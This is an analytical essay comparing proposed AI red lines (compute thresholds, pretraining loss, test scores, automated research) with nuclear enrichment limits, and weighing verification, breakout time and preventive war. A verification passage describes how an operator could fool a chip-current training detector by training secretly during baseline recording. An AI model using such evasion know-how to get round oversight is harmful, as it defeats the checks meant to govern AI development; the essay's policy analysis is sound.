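Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2024, and an American executive order of October 2023 set one of 10^26, according to the online reference article *Compute Thresholds*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10^26 figure in its AI safety law, SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A developer that crosses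 one of these thresholds takes on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is about as good a focal point as 20 percent enrichment. The number has no special technical significance, but it is round and officials in several governments already use it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) adds that compute is objective, that a developer can estimate it before training, and that others can verify it afterwards. Being able to estimate compute in advance would help provide the assurance that every threat needs, because a government that meant to comply could plan its training runs to stay below the line.

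A compute threshold can miss highly capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published internal data on how its models had improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records. If a rival had drawn its red line at 10^26 operations, some of the world's most capable models would have fallen below it.

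Anthropic said it had trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which few outsiders had expected. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that people generally overestimated the computing behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A few days earlier, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had put leading models at about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In response to the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs on the forum LessWrong, tentatively halved his guess for one family of Claude models, from the work of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

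Nesov also noted, in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the threshold would still have covered the most capable systems that year, but only until someone learned to train equally capable models with less compute.

### How fast a compute line loses its meaning

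Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly that happens. They put 179 models on one scale of ability and compared models that had needed different amounts of computing to reach similar levels. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. If a model needs 10^26 operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years its equal needs:

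10^26 ÷ g^t

The table shows this calculation for three rates. *Compute Thresholds* gives the lowest, and the highest is the top of the range that Ho and colleagues found.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
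| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At the central rate, 15 months after a model only just crossed the American line, a developer could match it with one that only just crossed the European line. After another 15 months, a model well below both lines could match it. The estimate is very uncertain. The bottom of the range is a factor of 1 a year, which would mean no erosion, and the top comes from a family of models whose results Ho and colleagues distrusted. But even a twofold yearly gain would make a compute line misleading within the lifetime of an ordinary arms-control agreement.

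The separative work needed to enrich uranium does not fall like this. With the same share of uranium-235 left in the waste, a kilogram of 90 percent uranium will take at least 193 SWU in 2050, as it did in the 1940s. Better centrifuges do the work faster but can't reduce the amount needed. If that amount had fallen sixfold a year instead, the kilogram would have needed 32 SWU after one year, about 5 after two and less than 1 after three, and no limit on centrifuges could have kept breakout time at a year for long.

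A second difference is that an enrichment level describes the product, while training compute describes only the effort used to make it. Uranium enriched to 90 percent is equally useful in a bomb however the state made it. A threat tied to training compute resembles a threat tied to the number of separative work units (SWU) a state has used, which Iran could have got around if it had found a way to enrich uranium with fewer of them.

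Regulators can tolerate the erosion because they can change the threshold. The AI Act instructs the European Commission to amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware (quoted in JD Supra's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*). Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that American rules use 10^25, which would offset about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as an "initial filter" to select models for closer study.

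A threat of war is much harder to revise. The line would have to move down every year to keep the same meaning, and each move would forbid training runs that the threatening state had tolerated the year before. A rival that had complied by staying at 5 × 10^25 would be in breach without having done anything new. It would also have reason to expect a lower line the next year, and so much less reason to comply with the current one. A state could publish the schedule in advance, but both sides would then have to accept the same forecast of algorithmic progress, and published estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

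### Pretraining loss

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the developer rewards good results. Unlike compute, which measures how much calculation went into training, pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss is better.

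In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed loss as a shared measure for AI developers. Companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called loss a good candidate for one such measure. The proposal is the closest AI equivalent of a cap on enrichment, though companies would impose it on themselves.

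In a response, Kaplan welcomed the measure and listed its drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could respect the limit and still use that stage to improve its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137. Radar Digital cautions that the companies ran the tests in different ways, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap between models with roughly the same loss.

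Rivals also could not tell how their own models would score on this measure, because OpenAI calculated its loss on text from its own code, which no other company has. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but think others would work better, partly because companies could game this one. They note that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its loss would understate its ability.

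Even an honestly reported measure can start changing faster without warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below its latest model's loss, compared with about four months at the new rate.

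### Test scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by having an AI system work out unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

If a government had announced in March that it would use force against any country whose AI scored above 50 percent, the threshold would have seemed far away, but a rival's developers passed it within eight months. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can also depend on the test set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3 percent on the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. OpenAI's model would therefore have been above or below a 75 percent threshold depending on which set-up the government meant. The particles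 at Fordow raised a similar problem, but inspectors could at least explain the difference in readings by what each sample measured.

The larger difficulty is that a perfect score on a set of puzzles harms nobody and matters only as a sign of other abilities, whereas uranium enriched to 90 percent is bomb material. The government would have had to persuade its own public and its rival that it would fight over a test score. The rival could also have avoided the penalty by keeping its best model away from the test.

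Nor do the scores climb evenly. Ho and colleagues model them with the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores respond to ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. As models improve, a government watching the scores would see almost no change at first, then a steep rise through the middle of the scale, and then a plateau near the top, where the test is too easy to tell models apart. Most tests reach that last stage within months or a few years.

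Combining many tests avoids this, which was the purpose of the formula. On the combined scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. But the zero point is the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, and Ho and colleagues admit that nobody can say what a score of 3 means. The ten best models of late 2025 lay within about 0.2 points of each other, about four months of progress, so several companies would soon have crossed any line on that scale.

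### Company thresholds

AI companies have set their own capability thresholds, at which they promise extra precautions. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the top level for cybersecurity, "Critical", covered models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. By December 2026, OpenAI had given that rating to two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest so far, which had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test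 in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI still judged that the result supported OpenAI's rating.

A company set a line in advance, judged that its own models had crossed it, and had a government body support the judgement. Netanyahu's line never had all three. Yet no foreign government appears to have threatened anyone over the company's line. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations, as potential victims, to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the AI Security Institute said that the speed of progress had caught it off guard.

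The evidence is limited because the institute published its result only on 1 December, and a government that felt threatened might object in private. States also take some account of company thresholds. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to check. In this case, though, a government is using legal penalties to enforce commitments made by companies in its own territory.

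A foreign state would have good reasons not to borrow such a threshold for a threat. People can disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they have to be, and the company that wrote the definition can rewrite it. OpenAI also uses its threshold to decide when to add protections, not when to end the programme, much as American officials once used the 20 percent rule to decide which reactor fuel they could export.

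### AGI and automated research

AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, would be an excellent focal point if everyone could recognise it, because many people treat it as the milestone that would matter most in a contest between great powers. But *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd for the American research institute RAND, calls it an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold".

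"Unknowable" may be too strong, since an AI system that could do every desk job better than the people now doing it would settle most arguments about whether AGI had arrived. But there is a long period before that when a system is far better than people at some work and worse at other work, and each side can choose the definition that suits it. Netanyahu's phrase "nuclear weapons capability" was also open to different definitions, but Israel could translate it into 240 kilograms of uranium, and nobody has found an equivalent measure for AGI. Mitre and Predd conclude that governments face increasingly advanced AI whether or not companies cross the threshold soon, and should prepare without waiting for it.

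The danger may depend on the gap between countries rather than on any fixed level of AI capability. Delaney argues for this view in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which examines the theory that China would sabotage American projects to prevent the United States from building superintelligence alone. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good, an American breakthrough does not leave China helpless. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city even if the enemy has a thousand, so a line on Iran's uranium can be set without considering anyone else's stock, but a line on American AI would have to move as China's AI improved.

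The most promising milestone is the automation of AI research. If AI systems could do all the work of building better AI systems, progress might accelerate sharply, a process known as recursive self-improvement. *Trust but Verify* defines it as the point at which AI "fully automates" AI research and development. The word "fully" gives this line the advantage Schelling saw in "no gas", because zero human researchers is easier to recognise than 20 percent of the previous number. But like a line drawn at an assembled weapon, it could come too late, since a laboratory with a handful of people left might move almost as fast as one with none.

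Delaney calls this putative red line "quite fuzzy and continuous" and expects that a country could approach it by salami slicing, adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs a little at a time. Attempts to measure it support his description. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of research that AI performs, which would at least create a common figure. But when METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic from the inside, it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports significant uncertainty among both its evaluators and Anthropic's researchers about how to combine that evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model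 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

A government could watch for the acceleration instead of its cause. In simulations, the scale developed by Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when the pace hadn't changed, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. That error rate is alarming if a detection could trigger a war, though tolerable if it only serves as a warning. Applied to real models, the method showed that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in the spring of 2024. A state that had set its red line at a doubling would have had to decide whether 1.95 was close enough.

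### The best case for an AI marker

The 20 and 60 percent enrichment markers were also chosen more because of circumstance than physics. An arbitrary number can work as a marker if people keep using it, so the fact that nothing in particular happens at 10^26 operations is a weak objection to using that number as a compute threshold.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The organisers' examples included bans on giving AI control over nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human permission. These bans rest on differences of kind rather than degree, and they would bind every country equally, as the ban on poison gas did. Of all the candidates, they come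 closest to the limits Schelling thought adversaries could recognise and keep.

These bans would not serve the same purpose as an enrichment limit. A country could obey all of them and still build an AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, which a rival would consider going to war to prevent. The call also asked for shared prohibitions, which states would have different reasons to obey than a threat from another state.

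The most salient rule for limiting AI progress itself would be a ban on all work that improves AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the simplest version, which counts everything an AI company does as such work. They acknowledge that it would be easy to apply and hard to evade, but they prefer a narrower rule with fuzzier boundaries because the simplest version would also force companies to stop their safety research. A rival government would face the choice that the United States faced over enrichment. It could demand a total ban, which is clear but which the other side is least likely to accept, or it could allow some work, and both sides would have to keep defining what is allowed.

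That leaves a freeze on the size of training runs as the strongest candidate. If the leading American and Chinese developers publicly capped their training runs at 10^26 operations, the number might become a marker through use, as 60 percent did. But models trained under a freeze would keep getting better, whereas the uranium that Iran enriched to 60 percent in 2025 was no closer to weapons-grade, per kilogram, than the uranium it had enriched to that level in 2021. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, improved methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year at a fixed level of compute, more than half of the 0.55 that the best models were gaining without a freeze.

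## Measuring AI progress, warning time and what could be struck

Someone would have to check compliance with a cap on training runs. In Iran, inspectors weighed the uranium, analysts used the weight to estimate how many weeks Iran would need to enrich enough for a bomb, and an attacker knew roughly which plants and tunnels to target. With AI, outsiders can estimate how many chips a rival has, but they know much less about what its models can do, how soon those models might become dangerous, or how much an attack would set the rival back.

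### No common referee

No international body reports on AI models as the IAEA does on uranium. Developers decide what to publish, and they keep some of their strongest models private. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan released in December 2026, ended with three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic judged the November model to be well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. OpenAI's curve, published two weeks earlier, also ended with an unreleased model. A government that judged either company by its public models would have underestimated it, and could correct the mistake only because the companies chose to publish their curves.

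Outside testers depend on the same companies. When METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, it used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI. OpenAI paid for them, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). A foreign government could easily dismiss METR's findings for that reason, even if they are correct. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028, but Beijing has little reason to trust inspectors certified by an American state.

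Anthropic concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. This would be the closest arrangement yet to resident inspectors, but Anthropic is offering the access voluntarily.

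Even testers with full access can run out of tests hard enough to show the limits of a model's abilities. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities, and so its risks, stay below some level. Once a model passes every available test, the testers know only that its ability is at least as high as the tests can measure. Similarly, an inspector whose equipment could measure enrichment only up to 60 percent couldn't tell how far above that level a sample was.

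The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about measures more modest than inspection. In September 2026 they proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. By November they were moving ahead with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither government would learn from it how good the other's unreleased models were.

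### What satellites can see at Horinger

Outsiders can learn a surprising amount about data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images and public records to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. One group of buildings looked almost identical to the others but had few cooling towers, so they assumed it held no powerful AI chips and left it out. The other four buildings could support 286 megawatts. In one image, coloured ghosting around the fans showed that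 the blades were turning, and in another, vapour hung over at least one tower. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

They couldn't see the chips, so they estimated the number from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the usual unit of comparison, or about 7 percent of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the top is almost four times the bottom. By comparison, even the IAEA's roughest on-site measurements of uranium were accurate to within about 10 percent.

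Satellites can also give nearly two years' warning of new computing capacity, which nobody gets for a new centrifuge cascade in a tunnel. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023, and the first building started running in June 2025. Another building was under construction in August 2026 and should open in early 2028.

But analysts can learn little about the models inside a building from its capacity. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of user, and the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, with the fans running in both cases. Two developers with equal numbers of chips can get very different results if one has better methods. American analysts overestimated the computing behind Claude even though they could use the models every day, and they would have a harder time with a Chinese laboratory's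 secret project.

The chips that matter may also be somewhere else. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 data centres in China and noted that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than twelve times the estimate for Horinger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like banks' "know your customer" rules to learn how China is getting around US chip controls.

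### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed ways to learn more about a state's AI development, mostly for treaties that both sides want. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a hard case, in which a state spends billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on defeating the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. These methods include technical checks, such as searching chips for hidden backdoors and accounting for the operations they perform, and protection for whistleblowers whose own government wants to silence them.

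The proposals of late 2026 are more specific, and several would measure how companies divide their computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing goes to developing better AI, to safety research and to serving customers. Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are being used as reported and that the company has no other chips. Nuclear inspectors in Iran likewise had to check declared activities and search for undeclared plants, and the search was always harder.

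Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe records in which a company would log the chip-hours each job used, along with details such as the user, model and type of chip. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts its research on new capabilities from 66 percent of its computing to 20 percent. They admit that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

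Another approach does not rely on the operator's logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil placed outside an AI chip to measure the current flowing into it. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, trained a model, or ran a finished one (inference). He then fitted a detector to the idle and inference recordings alone, as if training were banned. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of training periods, including training disguised in five ways. When he hid training in short bursts between permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

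It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate applied separately to each of the roughly 113,000 chips at Horinger, inspectors would get nearly 13,000 false alarms an hour. A working system would have to pool the chips' signals first. More worryingly, Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like, the detector can miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

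Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking that chips do no training at all is probably technically easier than checking that training stays below a limit. The first kind of check could support a complete pause, while the second would let some training continue. Enforcing a red line at 10^26 operations would require the second kind. "No training" is also an easier rule to recognise than a limit, as "no gas" was.

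None of these verification methods is ready. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, groups the options into human oversight, mathematical proof and monitoring of the infrastructure, and says that their maturity varies. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Interest is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to work on how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

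Even with better tools, a government that wanted to threaten force would face two problems. Most of these checks measure effort, so a rival with better methods could comply and still pull ahead. Apart from satellites and spies, almost all of them also need the rival's cooperation. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into both a state's military secrets and its commercial ones. A state under threat would also share Iran's worry that an honest declaration could serve as a list of targets.

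### Trying to calculate an AI breakout time

An AI version of breakout time would need the same inputs as the calculation for uranium.

| Input | Uranium | AI | Do outsiders know the AI figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End point | 27.8 kg at 90 percent | Enough ability for a decisive advantage | No: nobody agrees on what that is |
| Current stock | Kilograms at each enrichment level | The best internal model, plus methods not yet used | No: companies can keep both secret |
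| Work still needed | SWU, from a fixed formula | Computing needed to close the gap | No: there is no formula, and better methods keep reducing the amount |
| Rate of work | Centrifuges times output | Chips times speed times the share used for training | Partly: they can estimate the chips but not the share |

The last row is the only one that outsiders can begin to fill in. Epoch AI puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so suppose the chips manage a third of it. The site could then perform the 10^26 operations of the American threshold in:

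10^26 ÷ (1.6 × 10^20 ÷ 3) = 1.9 million seconds, or about 22 days

Cottier and Bye's range for the number of chips gives a time of 12 to 49 days. Colossus 2, with about 14 times the capacity, would need less than two days. These are minimum times, because they assume that every chip works on one training run. By the same arithmetic, if a company had a million H100-equivalents and auditors lost track of 6 percent, the missing 60,000 could finish such a run in about a month.

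A government gets years of warning when a rival builds new data centers, but it might have only weeks between the rival's decision to start a large training run and the finished model. It would probably not detect that decision, because starting a run doesn't require any visible change to a data center's roof.

The calculation also stops at an arbitrary number, 10^26 operations. Performing that many does not give a state the AI equivalent of one bomb's worth of uranium, and nobody knows how many would. Suppose a dangerous model would take a thousand times as much computing as the rival's best one, using today's methods. If the rival added no chips and relied on better methods, it would need about 21 months if those methods became fifty times as efficient each year, or about ten years if they became twice as efficient each year. Analysts could at least trace their disagreements over Iran's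 breakout time to particular assumptions and correct some of them, but the end point of this calculation is itself a guess.

The stock is just as hard to measure, partly because some of it consists of ideas. Lifland warns that if an agreement only delays training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods and save them up, so progress could jump when the next run goes ahead. He calls this a "software overhang". It resembles a stock of 60 percent uranium because most of the work is already done and the last step can be quick. Inspectors can't measure a laboratory's unused ideas the way they could weigh Iran's uranium, so a rival could shorten its breakout time while obeying a freeze.

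Expert forecasts imply very different breakout times for AI. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, predicts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. At the end of 2026, that would leave about a year at most. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives no date, because he expects very powerful AI to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and thinks many of its advantages will take years to become useful. James Fearon, in the same collection as Brundage, doubts that AI would ever let a country reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, so the breakout time may be infinite if that is the end point a government fears.

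These experts are partly answering different questions, since doing office work, transforming an economy and destroying an enemy's missiles are different achievements. But a government that attached a threat to "AGI" would have to choose one of them, and its rival would have to guess which. American and Israeli officials disagreed about when to act over uranium enrichment, but by 2025 both could start from an estimate that breakout would take days.

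### Models can be copied, data centres can't

Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent is a physical stock. Iran can bury it or move it, and could send it abroad under a deal, but if someone destroys it, Iran has to enrich more to replace it. A trained model, by contrast, is a set of computer files. Its owner can store copies in several places at almost no cost, and they will survive the loss of the data centre where the model was trained.

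Methods are even harder to destroy. Larsen and colleagues point out that unused improvements can leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers. Models can also pass on some of their ability through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, writes that Chinese companies have trained their models partly this way, using American ones. An attack on one laboratory would not remove what others had already learned from it.

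A model still needs chips to run, and its developer needs many more to train the next one. Chips and data centres are therefore the closest equivalent of centrifuges. Destroying them would slow a rival's progress and limit how widely it could use the models it already had. Iran was in a comparable position after the June 2025 strikes, when it had lost its main enrichment plants but probably kept its uranium.

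An attack would achieve more before a training run finished than after. Israel had a similar deadline at Osirak, but it could estimate when the reactor would start. A training run can end without anyone outside the company knowing, and a copy of the model may be stored elsewhere the same day.

Data centres are much easier to find than enrichment plants, which makes them easier targets in that respect. A secret enrichment plant could fit in the space of two hockey rinks, and the IAEA has yet to locate Iran's newest one at Isfahan. At Horinger, by contrast, builders demolished whole villages, and Cottier and Bye could examine the site with images that anyone can buy. A state could put its chips underground, but it would still have to supply hundreds of megawatts of power and get rid of the heat.

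This argument is right about very large sites, and it qualifies the usual claim that nuclear programmes are visible and AI is not. But satellites can't show which data centre matters. Natanz did little besides enrich uranium, whereas a large data centre may be training a military model, serving a bank, or both. Bombing a data centre would do a lot of civilian damage, and the attacker might not know whether it had hit the right one.

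There are also too many targets. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A government that expected an attack could spread out its chips, harden the buildings and hide what it could. By August 2026, Horinger had taken about 11 percent of all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold, so completely destroying it would have left most of those chips untouched.

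To strike the computing capacity that China rents abroad, an attacker would have to bomb countries that were not party to the dispute. But this capacity can be cut off without bombing, because a cloud company can end a customer's access remotely, whereas no supplier could take back uranium that Iran had already enriched. According to Parekh, the American government and AI companies moved in November 2026 to cut Chinese developers off from smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models.

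Reaching a given level of ability may not require a large, visible site for long. If the computing needed falls sixfold a year, a model that takes all of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents today would take 13,500 after one year and 375 after three, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building. A state that wanted the most advanced models would still need enormous sites, which satellites would find. But a state content to reach today's level a few years late could do so in a building that would not stand out in satellite images.

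## Does the lack of a marker make preventive war less likely?

A government that feared a rival's AI would have no agreed marker to watch, little idea how close the rival was to a dangerous model, and hundreds of possible targets. Some analysts think these difficulties would keep it from attacking, while others think they would lead it to attack earlier, based on a guess.

### Why leaders might wait

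AI improves in small steps, so a government considering an attack faces the usual problem of preventive war, that no single day looks like the last chance to act. A leader who can't point to such a day will struggle to explain to voters or legislators why war has become necessary. Allies have nothing definite to agree on either, and most will find the danger less urgent than the government that wants to attack does. So the leader puts off the decision, and the same reasons for delay still apply a month later.

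Mazarr is firmest that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) to arrive unevenly, and thinks leaders will notice this and feel less tempted to strike. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to him to be considering an attack. American officials assumed they were ahead, and Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model.

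In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the difficulty of making a public case for preventive war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity", which is how training a model looks from outside. They also expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

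The step about allies is the weakest in the argument, because a government willing to act alone doesn't need others to agree on a threshold. Israel and the United States attacked Iran without broad support.

Some good reasons to expect restraint don't depend on markers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that advanced cyber weapons could make attacks a little less likely, because a commander who can't tell whether the enemy has penetrated his systems can't be confident that a complex operation will work. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that China might be happy to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can, and then put the technology to better use. Sabotaging American laboratories would defeat that plan. If leaders hold back for reasons like these, a clear marker would change little.

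Mazarr writes that the calm "could all change" if a single, profound threshold appeared and forced one side to face strategic defeat. Rendall and colleagues share this reservation. They think a state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, especially if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. On this view, a clear threshold is dangerous because frightened leaders would take it as a sign that they had run out of time.

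### What raises the odds

The most direct study of the question is RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables that it uses to judge the risk:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well an attack, or another preventive measure, would work
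- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger.

The study considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The probability is higher when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and highest when they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

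A visible threshold is not one of the four variables, but it could affect them by convincing leaders that a shift in power was close. However, leaders who already believed this could attack without a marker, and leaders who saw AI as an ordinary technology would probably ignore one.

The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. An earlier version, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), reached the same conclusion. This weakens the argument about missing thresholds when the leader is the potential attacker. A country that already has AGI knows what it looks like and roughly what it took to build, so it can measure a rival's progress against its own. A country that is behind has no such yardstick, so the lack of a marker may protect the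 leader from attack more than it protects the countries catching up.

These arguments rest on scenarios, because no state has yet gone to war over AI. Clark discusses the problem that telling leaders how powerful AI might become helps them prepare but may also give them a reason to attack. Mueller advises a government that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He admits that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it, because they want investment, and that they have more influence on this subject than the government.

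### Why leaders might attack early

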